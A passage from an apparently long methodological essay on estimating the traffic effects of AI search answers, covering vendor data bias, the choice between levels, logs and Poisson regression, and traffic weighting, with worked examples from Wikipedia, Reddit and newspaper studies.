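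The test is suggestive but not strong. A two-hour outage that stopped every visit would cut the day's total by about 8%, and the drop would be smaller if people searched again later, perhaps smaller than the ordinary variation between days. The Bing outage lasted longer, so it provides stronger evidence. An AI launch also differs from an outage because it changes traffic for months, which gives the vendor's model time to adjust.

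Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe three ways in which a vendor's processing could distort an estimated effect. One is smoothing. Vendors dampen sudden movements because most of them are noise, so a reported figure may be a blend of current traffic and a path predicted from the site's own past. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on that predicted path (a different use of the symbol from the exposed shares in the section on dates). Then

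$$\text{reported effect} = (1 - \lambda) \times \text{true effect} + \lambda \times \text{effect in the smoothed series}$$

Suppose a launch immediately and permanently reduces a site's traffic by 100 visits a day. The vendor gives a weight of 0.6 to the average of the previous 30 days and 0.4 to the current day. On launch day that average contains only earlier days, so the reported loss is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The average then falls a little each day until it has dropped by the full 100.

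| Days after launch in the study | True loss per day | Loss in the smoothed series | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 100 | 0 | 40 |
| First 30 days | 100 | 48 | 69 |
| First 120 days | 100 | 87 | 92 |

A long study period mostly removes the problem. In a short one, the estimate is too small, and an event study would show the loss growing over a month, which a researcher could easily mistake for people gradually changing their habits.

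Another error arises when a vendor uses traffic from one source to estimate traffic from another. Suppose an AI launch moves some people from Google to Bing, and a site loses 100 visits from Google and gains 10 from Bing. Because Bing visits are rare in its panel, the vendor averages the measured change in Bing visits with a prediction equal to 20% of the change in Google visits. It then reports a change of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × (−100) = −5, although Bing visits rose. Studies that compare channels, such as search and chatbot visits, are the most vulnerable to this error.

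The last error is in calibration. A vendor that believes it sees 10% of a site's visits multiplies its count by ten. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give the example of a start-up whose visits rise from 1,000 to 1,200 after a website features it. The new visitors are easier for the vendor to observe, so it now sees 15% of visits, or 180, but believes it sees 20%. It reports 900 visits, a fall of 100, when visits rose by 200.

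This last error deserves the most attention in studies of AI launches, because it applies to a site's entire traffic and not only to the change. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the vendor's true coverage to the coverage it assumes, before the launch ($\rho_0$) and after ($\rho_1$). For a site with $y_0$ visits before the launch and a true effect $\theta$,

$$\text{reported effect} = \rho_1\theta + (\rho_1 - \rho_0)\,y_0$$

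Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits a day and truly loses 50, close to the 5% in the Wikipedia study. If $\rho$, the ratio of reported to true visits, rises from 1 to 1.05, the reported loss is 2.5 visits. If it falls to 0.95, the reported loss is 97.5. AI answers could plausibly shift $\rho$ by that much, because the visitors who stop coming may differ in age or device from those who stay. A comparison site doesn't help unless the vendor's calibration for it drifts in the same way.

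To illustrate the first two errors, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan simulated two websites over 120 days. From day 60, one of them lost an average of 120 visits a day. They ran the same DiD regression on the true traffic and on three versions that a vendor might report, which differed only in how the vendor used data from a second traffic source.

| How the vendor uses the second source | Estimate from true traffic | Estimate from reported traffic |
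|---|---|---|
| Passes on half of its change | −115.8 | −68.2 |
| Passes on almost twice its change | −115.8 | −170.3 |
| Passes on most of its change with the sign reversed | −115.8 | +33.9 |

All the estimates are statistically significant, including the false gain. The simulation shows that a sound design can fail with processed data, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose the settings to produce one result of each kind. In the simulation, 85% of each reported figure came from the vendor's model, but nobody outside the companies knows the real weights.

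### Checking vendors against real counts

Jansen and colleagues, whose 2022 study Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, compared Similarweb with first-party data from Google Analytics on 86 websites and found significant differences in visits, visitors and time on site. A DiD study can still work with such gaps in level. If a vendor always reports 80% of a site's true traffic, a 5% loss in true traffic also appears as a 5% loss in the vendor's data. The gap becomes a problem if it changes at the launch, which a comparison of averages can't show.

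Pixel Envy used the US government's web analytics, which cover 1.55 billion sessions a month, as a rough check on changes over time. Google's ordinary results supplied 44.1% of that traffic in 2025, down from 46.4% the year before, a much smaller decline than Similarweb had estimated for search traffic. But government sites differ from news sites because people use them for tasks an AI summary can't do, such as renewing a passport.

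Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan list 25 papers that rely on Similarweb or Semrush data and flag 18 of them as at risk of bias, including Zhao and Berman's newspaper study and Burtch and colleagues' study of Stack Overflow, which used Similarweb data to find a 12% loss of visitors. They flag papers for depending on modelled data, and note that this doesn't establish that a result is wrong.

Researchers can defend their use of these data by checking them against an independent source. Miller and colleagues, who used Similarweb to study a European privacy law, checked it against a separate audience measure for some German sites, and their paper was not flagged. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite Zhao and Berman's comparison of traffic sources as an example of vendors' data leading to different findings. In the 2026 version, however, the estimates from Comscore's household panel and the two vendors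 are similar in size. This is decent evidence that vendor processing did not create the effect, although the panel would have the same error as the vendors' data if it under-represented the same readers.

Agreement between figures can also be accidental. *AI Overviews in Germany*, by SISTRIX, which sells search data, estimates that Wikipedia loses 31.6 million clicks a month in Germany, or 5.56% of its Google traffic there. This is close to the October estimate of 5.45% but does not confirm it, because every searcher in Germany has the feature, while most readers of English Wikipedia in 2024 lived outside the United States. If the product worked the same way in both places, the German figure should be clearly larger.

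Wikipedia would be a good test of the vendors because both kinds of data exist for it. A researcher could run the October design on a vendor's estimates of search traffic to the English, German and French editions and see whether a loss of about 5% appears. If it didn't, that vendor's data would be a poor guide to the effect on a newspaper whose logs are private.

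## Levels, logs and Poisson regression

Parallel trends can mean that, without the launch, visits to both groups would have changed by the same number or by the same percentage. The choice matters little when the groups are similar in size, but English Wikipedia articles get six to ten times as many visits as their counterparts in the comparison languages. The April version of the Wikipedia study assumed equal changes in the number of visits, and the October version assumed equal percentage changes. That switch alone explains nearly all of the fall in the headline effect from 15% to 5%.

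Economists have warned about the choice between levels and logs since at least the 1990s. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) still call it "ever-bothersome" in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*.

### Equal numbers or equal percentages

Suppose an exposed edition falls from 1,000 visits a day to 900, while a small comparison edition falls from 100 to 95. If the exposed edition would have lost the same number of visits without the product, it would have had 995, so the product reduced its daily visits by 95. If it would have lost the same 5%, it would have had 950, so the product reduced them by 50.

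Both versions of the assumption can hold at once only in two trivial cases. Let $T$ and $C$ be the average visits of the two groups before the launch, and suppose that without it both would have changed by the same factor $r$. The treated group would then have changed by $T(r-1)$ visits and the comparison group by $C(r-1)$. These are equal only if

$$T = C \quad\text{or}\quad r = 1,$$

that is, if the groups started at the same size or if traffic would not have changed at all. Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, reaches the same conclusion for nonlinear models in general: except in special cases, assuming parallel trends on one scale rules it out on the other.

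A stronger requirement is that parallel trends hold on every scale, including logs, square roots and any other transformation that preserves the order of outcomes. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that this holds in essentially three cases. Treatment may be as good as random, so that both groups would have the same distribution of outcomes without treatment. Each group's distribution of outcomes without treatment may stay the same over time. Or the population may be a mixture of one part that fits the first case and another that fits the second.

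Their example of the mixture uses workers' earnings. Half of each group are young workers, whose earnings rise over time and look the same in both groups. The other half are older workers, whose earnings differ between the groups but never change. Average earnings then rise by 10.47 in both groups, from 22.65 to 33.12 in one and from 51.10 to 61.57 in the other, and the average logarithm of earnings rises by 0.50 in both. (Even here the two averages grow by different percentages, 46% and 20%, because the average of the logs isn't the log of the average.)

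Wikipedia traffic doesn't fit any of the three cases. English articles get far more visits than German ones, and visits to nearly all articles in both languages fall in summer. So a study of Wikipedia has to justify the scale it uses.

The data sometimes show that the scale matters. If parallel trends held on every scale, the analyst could work out the full distribution of outcomes that the treated group would have had without treatment, and the share of the group at each outcome could not be negative. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US minimum-wage increases between 2007 and 2015 and found that parallel trends on every scale implied a negative number of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. The problem disappeared when they used 2010 as the starting year. The test detects only the clearest failures, so passing it doesn't show that the choice of scale is harmless.

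### The April data on both scales

The April version's summary figures are enough to recompute its main result on either scale:

| Daily views per article | Before 22 March 2024 | After | Change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
| Comparison editions, pooled | about 153 | about 133 | about −21 | about −13.5% |

If English and comparison articles would have lost equal numbers of views without AI Overviews, English articles would have lost 21 views a day each and averaged 1,437. They actually averaged 1,216, so the estimated effect is a loss of 221 views a day, or 15% of the earlier average. If both groups would instead have lost equal percentages, English articles would have lost 13.5% and averaged 1,261, so the estimated effect is a loss of 45 views a day, or 3.6% of 1,261.

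These figures match the regression estimates from Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan. Their main linear regression estimated a loss of 220.5 views. Their Poisson regression, a robustness check, estimated a loss of 3.5%. The small difference from 3.6% comes from rounding in the averages. A third model, which used logarithms and weighted articles by their earlier traffic, estimated a loss of 8.1%. The section on weighting by traffic discusses those weights.

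All three estimates are negative, and the April version presents them as confirming one another, but a 3.5% loss of Wikipedia traffic is very different from a 15% loss. Across the 52,262 articles, the proportional estimate is a loss of about 2.4 million views a day, and the estimate in levels is a loss of 11.5 million.

The Poisson estimate is smaller because Poisson regression assumes English would have lost 197 views anyway, while the levels regression assumes 21. The methods differ only in this assumption. As the derivation below shows, both use the same four averages, and a popular article affects those averages equally in each. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan were therefore wrong to attribute the smaller estimate to Poisson regression giving less weight to articles with extremely high traffic.

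So English would have lost 176 of the 221 views in the headline estimate, or four-fifths, just by shrinking at the same rate as the other editions. This may also explain why English articles appeared to lose 181 views a day during Google's limited test, as described in the section on treatment dates. A general spring decline in traffic produces a loss of about that size in raw counts even without any AI product.

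The same caution applies to the April version's results by topic. The estimated losses were 19.6% for culture, 16.6% for geography, 9.9% for history and society, and 7.4% for science and technology. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that a short AI answer is a better substitute for a culture article than for a scientific one. That is plausible, but the estimates are in levels, so a topic whose traffic fell in every language would also show a large English loss. Culture articles are also the most likely to have entered the sample because of a film release or a death and then lost traffic in every language. Comparing percentage changes within each topic would separate these explanations.

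### When the sign changes

The choice of scale can also change the sign of the estimate. McConnell (2024), in *Can't See the Forest for the Logs*, gives a simulated example in which a comparison group rises from 10 to 12 and a treated group from 20 to 23. The treated group gained one more unit than the comparison group, so the estimate in levels is positive. But it grew by 15% while the comparison group grew by 20%, so the proportional estimate is −4.2%.

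McConnell also works out when this happens. In the notation used here, with $\Delta_C$ for the change in the comparison group, the two estimates have opposite signs when the estimate in levels lies between zero and

$$\Delta_C \times \frac{T - C}{C}.$$

If both groups had changed by the same percentage, the estimate in levels would equal the comparison group's percentage change multiplied by the gap in size between the groups. For the pooled April data, that is −13.5% of 1,305 views, or −176. The actual estimate in levels is −221, which is a larger drop, so both methods find a loss.

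The sign does change for some individual languages. In proportional terms, English gained 35% relative to Hindi, as the section on comparison groups showed. In levels, the same data give a loss of 197 views per English article, or 13.5%. Neither figure is a credible estimate of the effect of AI Overviews, but an analyst who looked only at levels would see nothing wrong.

McConnell surveyed the difference-in-differences papers published in one leading economics journal from 2018 to 2022 and found that 30 of the 46 with a continuous outcome took the log of at least one such outcome. When McConnell re-analysed a study of a 1967 extension of the US minimum wage, the log regression showed earnings in the newly covered industries rising by about 6.6% in the first years, but the regression in dollars showed no clear effect. Workers in those industries had initially earned about 30% less than the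 comparison group, so even a moderate difference in starting levels can change a conclusion.

### Why Poisson regression gives a ratio of ratios

The section on comparison groups used a shortcut to calculate the October version's estimates, dividing the English change by the comparison edition's change. The shortcut is exact, and proving this takes little more than multiplication.

Poisson regression models the average outcome as a product:

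$$E[Y_{it}] = A_i \, d_t \, e^{\beta D_{it}}$$

Here $A_i$ is a factor for each unit, $d_t$ is a factor for each period, and $D_{it}$ marks exposure as before. The fixed effects from the opening section enter as $A_i = e^{\alpha_i}$ and $d_t = e^{\delta_t}$, so they now multiply instead of adding. The launch multiplies the average by $e^{\beta}$, so the percentage effect is $e^{\beta} - 1$.

The method chooses the parameters so that predicted and actual visits have the same total in three kinds of place:

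1. for each unit, summed over all periods, because each unit has its own factor
2. for each period, summed over all units, because each period has its own factor
3. for treated units after the launch, because $\beta$ applies to exactly those observations.

Together these conditions make the predicted total equal the actual total for each group in each period. Condition 3 does this for the treated group after the launch. Condition 1 makes the treated group's totals match over the whole study, so they must also match before the launch. Condition 2 makes the combined totals for both groups match in each period, so the comparison group's totals must match in each period too.

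Now write the predicted totals out. If every unit appears in every period, each total splits into a sum over units times a sum over periods:

$$T_0 = \Big(\sum_{\text{treated}} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{\text{before}} d_t\Big), \qquad T_1 = e^{\beta}\Big(\sum_{\text{treated}} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{\text{after}} d_t\Big)$$

$$C_0 = \Big(\sum_{\text{comparison}} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{\text{before}} d_t\Big), \qquad C_1 = \Big(\sum_{\text{comparison}} A_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{\text{after}} d_t\Big)$$

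Dividing makes everything cancel except the effect:

$$\frac{T_1/T_0}{C_1/C_0} = e^{\beta}$$

Averages give the same result as totals because the numbers of articles and months also cancel. The result requires two groups, one treatment date and a *balanced panel*, meaning a figure for every unit in every period. The October version meets all three conditions. Its German sample has 12,998,102 observations, which is exactly 499,927 articles × 2 languages × 13 months.

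### The October estimates in levels

In the German sample, the average English article went from 4,222.13 search visits a month to 3,559.10, and the average German article from 624.45 to 556.75. The ratio of ratios is

$$\frac{3{,}559.10 / 4{,}222.13}{556.75 / 624.45} = \frac{0.8430}{0.8916} = 0.9455,$$

a loss of 5.45%, as published. Its logarithm is −0.0561, the published coefficient.

A linear regression in levels on the same data would compare a fall of 663 visits in English with a fall of 68 in German. The difference is 595 visits, or 14.1% of the English average before the launch. The same calculation for the other samples gives this table:

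| Data and comparison | Levels (equal numbers) | Poisson (equal percentages) |
|---|---|---|
| April, four editions pooled | −15.1% | −3.5% |
| October, German | −14.1% | −5.45% |
| October, French | −14.3% | −4.82% |
| October, Japanese | −15.5% | −16.53% |

The October version's headline estimate would have been about 14% with the April version's linear regression, and the April version's would have been 3.5% with Poisson regression. With the method held fixed, the other changes between the versions (articles, months, traffic measure, treatment date and comparison languages) together moved the estimate by only one or two percentage points.

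The column of estimates in levels looks reassuring because four quite different comparisons agree to within 1.5 points. But they agree because the comparison editions hardly enter the calculation. Let $g_E$ and $g_C$ be the percentage changes in English and in the comparison edition. As a share of earlier English traffic, the estimate in levels is

$$g_E - \frac{C_0}{T_0}\, g_C$$

German articles get 15% as many visits as English ones, so the formula subtracts only 15% of the German percentage decline from the English decline. English visits fell by 15.7% and German visits by 10.8%, so the estimated decline is 15.7 − 0.15 × 10.8, or about 14.1%. With a comparison edition this small, the method is close to a plain before-and-after comparison of English traffic, which the comparison group was meant to improve on.

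Assuming that both groups change by the same number of views also makes impossible predictions when the groups differ this much. Suppose a holiday cuts the average April English article's traffic by 12%, or 175 views a day. The average article in the comparison editions, which starts at 153 views a day, would also have to lose 175, which would put it below zero. Equal percentage changes are a much better guess for seasonal shifts in how many people look things up, so Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan were right to switch.

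### The Reddit estimates in proportions

The Reddit study has the same problem in a milder form. Its ordinary communities had about three times as many comments a day as its adult ones, and Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect in levels and then divided by the earlier average. The published averages give the proportional version:

| Per community per day | Ordinary communities | Adult communities | Levels | Equal percentages |
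|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 105.36 to 114.54 | 32.27 to 28.83 | +12.0% | +21.7% |
| Commenters | 53.64 to 60.01 | 12.95 to 12.66 | +12.4% | +14.4% |

Here the proportional estimate is larger. Adult communities, the comparison group, lost 3.4 comments a day, or 10.7%. Applying the same absolute decline to ordinary communities gives an estimated gain of 12.6 comments a day. If they had instead declined by the same percentage, they would have lost 11.2 comments a day, which raises the estimated gain to 20.4. More than half of that larger gain comes from the decline in the comparison group.

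The better estimate depends on why adult communities declined. If the cause affected all of Reddit, such as a change to the app, it would probably have reduced comments by a similar percentage everywhere, and 21.7% would be the better estimate. If the cause was specific to adult content, ordinary communities would not have declined, and their growth of 8.7% is the better estimate. The published 12.0% lies between these, but it relies on a platform-wide change removing the same number of comments from large and small communities, and there is no reason to expect that.

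One of the study's conclusions also depends on the scale. Zhang and colleagues point out that comments and commenters grew by nearly the same percentage, and infer that the gain came from more people joining in, not from existing commenters writing more. On a proportional scale, however, comments rose by 21.7% and commenters by 14.4%, so comments per commenter rose by about 6% relative to adult communities. This is because comments per person fell by 3% in ordinary communities and by 9% in adult ones. The data therefore support the claim that more people joined in, but it is unclear whether each person wrote more or less than they otherwise would have.

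Zhang and colleagues also used *changes-in-changes*, a method Athey and Imbens proposed in 2006 that doesn't require choosing a scale. It finds where a treated community's pre-launch activity would have ranked among the comparison communities, then uses the comparison communities' post-launch activity at that rank as the counterfactual. Taking logarithms doesn't change ranks, so the method gives the same answer in levels and logs.

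The results differ greatly by community size. At the median, ordinary communities had 3.3 comments a day and gained 2.1, or 63%. At the 90th percentile, they had 172 and gained 35, or 21%. The method still assumes that ordinary communities would have followed the same trend as adult ones of similar activity, so a decline specific to adult content would inflate these figures too.

### What a log regression measures

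Many researchers who want a percentage effect take the logarithm of the outcome and run an ordinary linear regression. A difference in logs, such as $\log(900) - \log(1{,}000)$, depends only on the ratio of the two numbers, so the coefficient is roughly a percentage change, but it estimates a different quantity from Poisson regression.

A hypothetical site has one popular article that gets 9,100 visits a day and nine obscure ones that get 100 each. An AI product takes 3% of the visits to the popular article and 20% of the visits to the others, while a comparison site doesn't change. The site loses 453 of its 10,000 visits, or 4.5%, which is what Poisson regression estimates. A log regression gives each article equal weight, so the nine obscure ones dominate and the estimated loss is 18%. The site's owner wants the first number, though a volunteer who looks after one of the small articles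 may care more about the second.

The log regression also gives a ratio of ratios, but of geometric means. A geometric mean is the result of averaging the logarithms and converting back. A given percentage change affects it equally whichever article it occurs in, whereas an ordinary average is affected more by changes in articles with more visits. Zhao and Berman estimate that blocking AI crawlers reduced newspapers' visits by about 7%. Their estimate uses logarithms, so it describes the average newspaper and not total readership.

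The medians published in the October version suggest that the two answers differ for Wikipedia. The median English article fell from 628 search visits a month to 541, and the median German article from 102 to 89. The ratio of those changes implies a 1.3% loss for English relative to German, compared with 5.45% for the averages. In the French sample, the medians imply a 4.5% gain for English. So a log regression that counted every article equally might well have found no loss of traffic. Part of this could come from the sampling rule, which hides some English losses among small articles. But the medians suggest that the loss of search visits was concentrated in heavily visited articles, unless the popular English and German articles were on different paths for some other reason.

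Researchers often confuse a change in the average log with a percentage change in the ordinary average. *Heterogeneous Elasticities, Aggregation, and Retransformation Bias* (2026) examined 416 articles that five leading economics journals published in 2020. More than a third used a regression with a logged outcome, and about 70% of those interpreted the coefficient as a percentage change in the ordinary average.

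### Bias when the spread changes

Reading a log coefficient that way goes wrong when the spread of outcomes changes differently in the two groups. Write each article's visits as an average $\mu$ multiplied by a random factor $\eta$ whose mean is 1. The logarithm of visits is $\log\mu + \log\eta$. Although $\eta$ averages 1, its logarithm averages less than zero, because a halving lowers the logarithm as much as a doubling raises it. The more variable $\eta$ is, the lower that average. If $\eta$ follows a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data, with log variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $\log \eta$ is $-\sigma^2/2$. The log estimate is then

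$$\beta_{\log} = \beta - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[(\sigma^2_{T1} - \sigma^2_{T0}) - (\sigma^2_{C1} - \sigma^2_{C0})\Big]$$

Suppose a product has no effect on average visits, but the standard deviation of log visits in the treated group rises from 1.0 to 1.1. The variance of log visits then rises by 0.21, and the log regression gives an estimated loss of about 10%. This could happen if AI answers sent more readers to some articles and fewer to others without changing the total.

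Santos Silva and Tenreyro raised this problem in 2006 for models of international trade, and McConnell calls it Jensen bias because it follows from Jensen's inequality. McConnell illustrates it with data on US civil servants after Woodrow Wilson's government introduced racial segregation. Average pay rose from $696 to $854 for Black employees and from $722 to $994 for the white employees matched to them. The ratio of ratios for these averages gives a relative loss of 10.9% for Black employees. Poisson regression gives exactly the same figure, while the log regression gives 7.4%.

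The 7.4% is a correct estimate of the change in geometric mean pay, but it is biased if the researcher wants to know the change in average pay.

### Logs and zeros

The logarithm of zero is undefined, and zeros are common in data on small websites. In the Reddit study, the community at the twentieth percentile had 0.06 comments a day, or about one every 17 days. The usual fix is to use $\log(1 + Y)$, as the April version's weighted log model does. Chen and Roth (2022) show in *Logs with zeros?* that if the treatment changes how often the outcome is zero, the choice of unit for the outcome can make the estimate any size.

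Take ten communities and a comparison group that doesn't change. Nine communities get 100 comments a day before and after a launch. The tenth goes from one comment a day to none. Total comments fell by 0.1%. Here is what a regression on $\log(1 + Y)$ reports:

| Unit | The tenth community goes from | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per hour | 0.042 to 0 | −0.4% |
| Comments per day | 1 to 0 | −6.7% |
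| Comments per month | 30 to 0 | −29% |
| Comments per year | 365 to 0 | −45% |

The communities are the same in every row. A percentage change from one comment to zero is −100%, and a change from zero to one is undefined. The transformation has to assign a finite value to such changes, and that value depends on the unit of measurement. Chen and Roth show that multiplying the outcome by a large number $a$ changes the estimate by about $\log(a)$ times the treatment's effect on the share of units above zero. In the example that effect is −0.1, so each switch from days to months or from months to years makes the apparent loss larger.

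Published estimates can be sensitive to the outcome's units. Chen and Roth re-ran ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is similar to $\log(1+Y)$. When they multiplied the outcomes by 100, as in changing dollars to cents, the estimate changed by more than 100% in five papers. It changed by less than 10% in only three, where the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros. Chen and Roth point out that choosing units that make most values large, as some researchers do to make adding 1 harmless, worsens the problem because changes to and from zero then dominate the estimate.

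The October version of the Wikipedia study avoids this problem by using Poisson regression. Setting the unpublished counts, about 3% of the German article-months after the launch, to 10 instead of 0 barely changes its estimate. In an unweighted regression on $\log(1 + Y)$, the same change would raise average German log traffic after the launch by about $0.03 \times \log(11)$, or 0.07. That is larger than the estimated effect of AI Overviews, and it would come from articles with ten visits a month or fewer.

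No cleverer transformation will help. Chen and Roth prove that when outcomes can be zero, no measure of the effect has all three of these properties:

- it averages the effects on individual units
- it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement
- the data can pin it down without assumptions about how each unit's treated and untreated outcomes are related.

Poisson regression estimates the change in total activity as a percentage of what the total would have been without the product, so large communities count for more. A researcher who cares about small communities could instead estimate two effects, one on whether a community has any activity and one on how much activity surviving communities have. Researchers can usually only put bounds on the second effect, because they don't know which surviving communities would have died without the product.

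### What Poisson regression assumes

Poisson regression works if the model for the *average* is right, even if the data don't follow a Poisson distribution. This is because the three conditions in the derivation only make predicted and actual totals agree, and it is why the method's full name is Poisson *pseudo*-maximum likelihood. The outcome can be fractional, zeros need no special treatment, and the variance can be far larger than the mean, whereas in a Poisson distribution the two are equal. Measuring visits per day instead of per month changes only the unit factors $A_i$, not $\beta$. *Difference in Differences and Ratio in Ratios* recommends the method for non-negative outcomes generally, after testing it in simulations and on real data. The method's standard errors need care, which the section on clustering covers.

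What the method does assume is that without the launch, total visits would have changed by the same percentage in both groups. Matching articles across languages helps with this less than it seems to. Suppose school subjects lose 20% of their visits every summer in every language, and entertainment loses none. If school subjects make up half of English traffic but only 30% of German traffic, English falls by 10% and German by 6%. The ratio of ratios is

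$$\frac{0.90}{0.94} - 1 = -4.3\%,$$

a false loss nearly as large as the October estimate, even though every article moved in step with its counterpart. The October regression has a constant for each article in each language and one for each month, so nothing in it allows for different seasons in different subjects. A researcher could add a separate constant for each article in each month. The model would then compare the English and German versions of the same article directly, and a school subject would no longer serve as a benchmark for a film.

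Poisson regression works with totals, so its estimate also moves with surges in traffic to single popular articles, such as those described in the previous section. These surges would barely change the estimate from a log regression.

### When to use levels

If the groups are about the same size, the two methods give nearly the same answer, and levels are easier to explain. Levels are also right when the changes that both groups share come in absolute amounts. For example, a crawler that fetches every article ten times a day adds ten daily requests to each page, whatever its popularity or language. Levels also suit outcomes that can be negative, such as a community's weekly net gain in members, because percentage changes make no sense for them.

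McConnell also argues that researchers who care about absolute amounts should use levels. That argument combines the question of how the groups would have moved without the launch with the question of what unit the reader wants the answer in. A website owner may well want the number of visits lost, but that is no evidence that a large site and a small one would have lost equal numbers without the launch. An analyst can estimate the effect in proportions and convert it afterwards, as the October version does when it turns its two percentages into about 100 million search visits a month. The levels estimate from the same German sample would be nearly 300 million a month.

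McConnell is more convincing in advising researchers to choose a scale by thinking about how the outcome moves before checking which graph looks more parallel. Pre-launch data often can't determine which scale is right. If traffic barely changes in those months, the groups look parallel on both scales, and the scales give different results only once traffic starts to move. Roth and Sant'Anna make the related point that several scales can fit the earlier period equally well but give different results for the later one.

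The most informative check would therefore use a period when traffic changed a lot and no product launched. For Wikipedia, this could be the drop in traffic from spring to summer 2023. If English and German search visits to the same articles fell by similar percentages over that period, the proportional model has good support. If English visits fell by about 4% more than German visits, a seasonal difference could explain most of the October estimate.

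## Weighting by traffic

An effect estimated from many pages is a weighted average, and the weights determine what it describes. Equal weights give the effect on the typical page, while weights proportional to traffic give the effect on the site's total traffic, most of which usually goes to a small share of pages. The two estimates can differ severalfold when AI answers affect popular and obscure pages differently.

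### The typical page and the typical visit

Take again the previous section's ten-article site, where an AI product takes 3% of the visits to one popular article (9,100 a day) and 20% of the visits to nine obscure ones (100 a day each). Weighting the log regression by traffic adds a third figure to the two given there:

| Estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Log regression, every article equal | 0.1 × log(0.97) + 0.9 × log(0.80) = −0.204 | −18.4% |
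| Log regression, weighted by traffic | 0.91 × log(0.97) + 0.09 × log(0.80) = −0.048 | −4.7% |
| Change in total traffic | −453 / 10,000 | −4.5% |

Weighting by traffic brings the log estimate close to the change in total traffic, but only because no article's traffic changed much. Suppose instead that two pages start with 1,000 visits each, and one rises to 2,000 while the other falls to 500. Total traffic grows by 25%, but the weighted log estimate is zero because a doubling and a halving cancel in logs.

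This is the Jensen bias from the previous section, and weighting by traffic doesn't remove it. News often moves traffic to individual Wikipedia articles this sharply.

### Weights from before the launch

Weights have to be based on pre-launch traffic because the product changes traffic. Suppose two pages each get 1,000 visits before the launch, and AI answers then take half of the visits to one and none from the other. The log estimate is a 29% loss with pre-launch weights but a 21% loss with post-launch weights, because the page that lost visits then counts for only a third of the average.

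*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021), the working paper for Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess's method, has a stricter rule, under which the weights may depend on which units were treated and when, but not on realised outcomes. Traffic just before the launch is also an outcome because it is the "before" figure in the comparison.

In the April version of their Wikipedia study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan ran a weighted log regression that gave each English article a weight equal to its share of pre-launch English views and split the same weight evenly among the article's comparison editions. If an article had 0.01% of English views and two comparison editions, each of those editions would get a weight of 0.005%.

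In the previous section's example, school subjects lost visits every summer in every language. Poisson regression showed a false loss of 4.3% because school subjects made up more of English traffic than of German. The April weights remove this false loss because they give each school subject the same weight in the comparison group as in English.

But an article in the news shortly before the launch gets a large weight because of that news, and then its traffic falls back. Here are two articles whose normal traffic is the same, on a product with no effect:

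| Average daily views | English before | English after | Comparison before | Comparison after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the news before the launch | 2,000 | 1,000 | 150 | 100 |
| In the news after the launch | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 150 |

Total views don't change in either language, so Poisson regression correctly estimates no effect. An unweighted log regression does too. The April weights are two-thirds for the first article and one-third for the second. With these weights, average log views fall by 0.231 in English and 0.135 in the comparison edition, producing a false loss of 9.1%. This bias arises because the news moved English traffic more. It is a particular risk in the April sample, which consists of articles that were once on most-viewed lists.

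The even split also gives small editions more influence, so Hindi's 38% decline counts for more than it does in the Poisson regression, where every comparison view counts equally. This should have made the estimated English loss smaller, but the weighted log estimate is a loss of 8.1%, more than twice the Poisson estimate. Articles at a temporary peak are a plausible reason for the larger estimate.

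Weighting each article by its views in an earlier year would keep the advantage and remove most of this bias. In the example, both articles would then get a weight of one-half, and the estimate would be zero.

### How Poisson regression weights pages

Poisson regression needs no explicit weights to give popular pages more influence. Let $y_{i0}$ and $y_{i1}$ be the average monthly visits to English article $i$ before and after the launch, and let $r$ be the factor by which the comparison edition's total changed. The ratio of ratios from the previous section can be rewritten as

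$$e^{\beta} = \sum_i w_i \,\frac{y_{i1}}{r\,y_{i0}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{y_{i0}}{\sum_j y_{j0}}$$

Each article's fraction is its actual traffic divided by the traffic it would have had if it had changed like the comparison edition. The fraction's weight is the article's share of English traffic before the launch. These weights include temporary peaks, but the method averages ratios instead of their logarithms, so a later surge in another article can offset a peak that has passed.

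In the October version, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan give this as a reason for choosing the method, since changes in high-traffic articles should contribute more to an estimate of total traffic.

That reason is correct. The opposite claim in the April version, which the previous section rejected, would be true if the comparison were with nonlinear least squares. That method fits the same multiplicative model but multiplies each article's prediction error by its predicted traffic, so huge pages dominate the estimate even more.

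### How few pages carry the estimate

Before the launch, English articles in the October version's German sample averaged 4,222 search visits a month, but the median was 628. The average was above the 75th percentile, 2,438. The largest monthly figure for one article was 12,503,258 visits.

The published percentiles give an upper bound on how much small pages can affect the Poisson estimate. The half of monthly observations with the fewest visits accounts for less than 5% of English search visits, and the quarter with the most accounts for at least 81%. If AI Overviews had halved visits to every article in the lower half and left the rest unchanged, the Poisson estimate would have been a loss of at most 2.3%.

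No single page could have produced the October result. The 12.5 million visits are 0.12% of the English total for the five months before the launch, so it would take about 46 surges of that size, with no counterpart in German, to create a false loss of 5.45%. A shift across many popular pages is a more realistic source of bias. In the April data, the busiest 5,187 articles shared across editions make up a tenth of the pages and more than 40% of the views. If news interest in them fell by 10 percentage points more in English than elsewhere, total English views would fall by about 4% even if AI had no effect.

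The skew also costs precision. A standard approximation for the number of equally weighted units that would give the same precision is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (s/m)^2}$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of traffic. With a mean of 4,222 and a standard deviation of 26,616, the 499,927 English articles are worth about 12,300. (The true number is somewhat higher, because the published standard deviation includes swings from month to month.) If each article's traffic changed at random by about 50%, independently of the others, the chance error in the English average would be about 0.07 percentage points with equal weights and 0.45 with traffic weights.

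### When weighting improves precision

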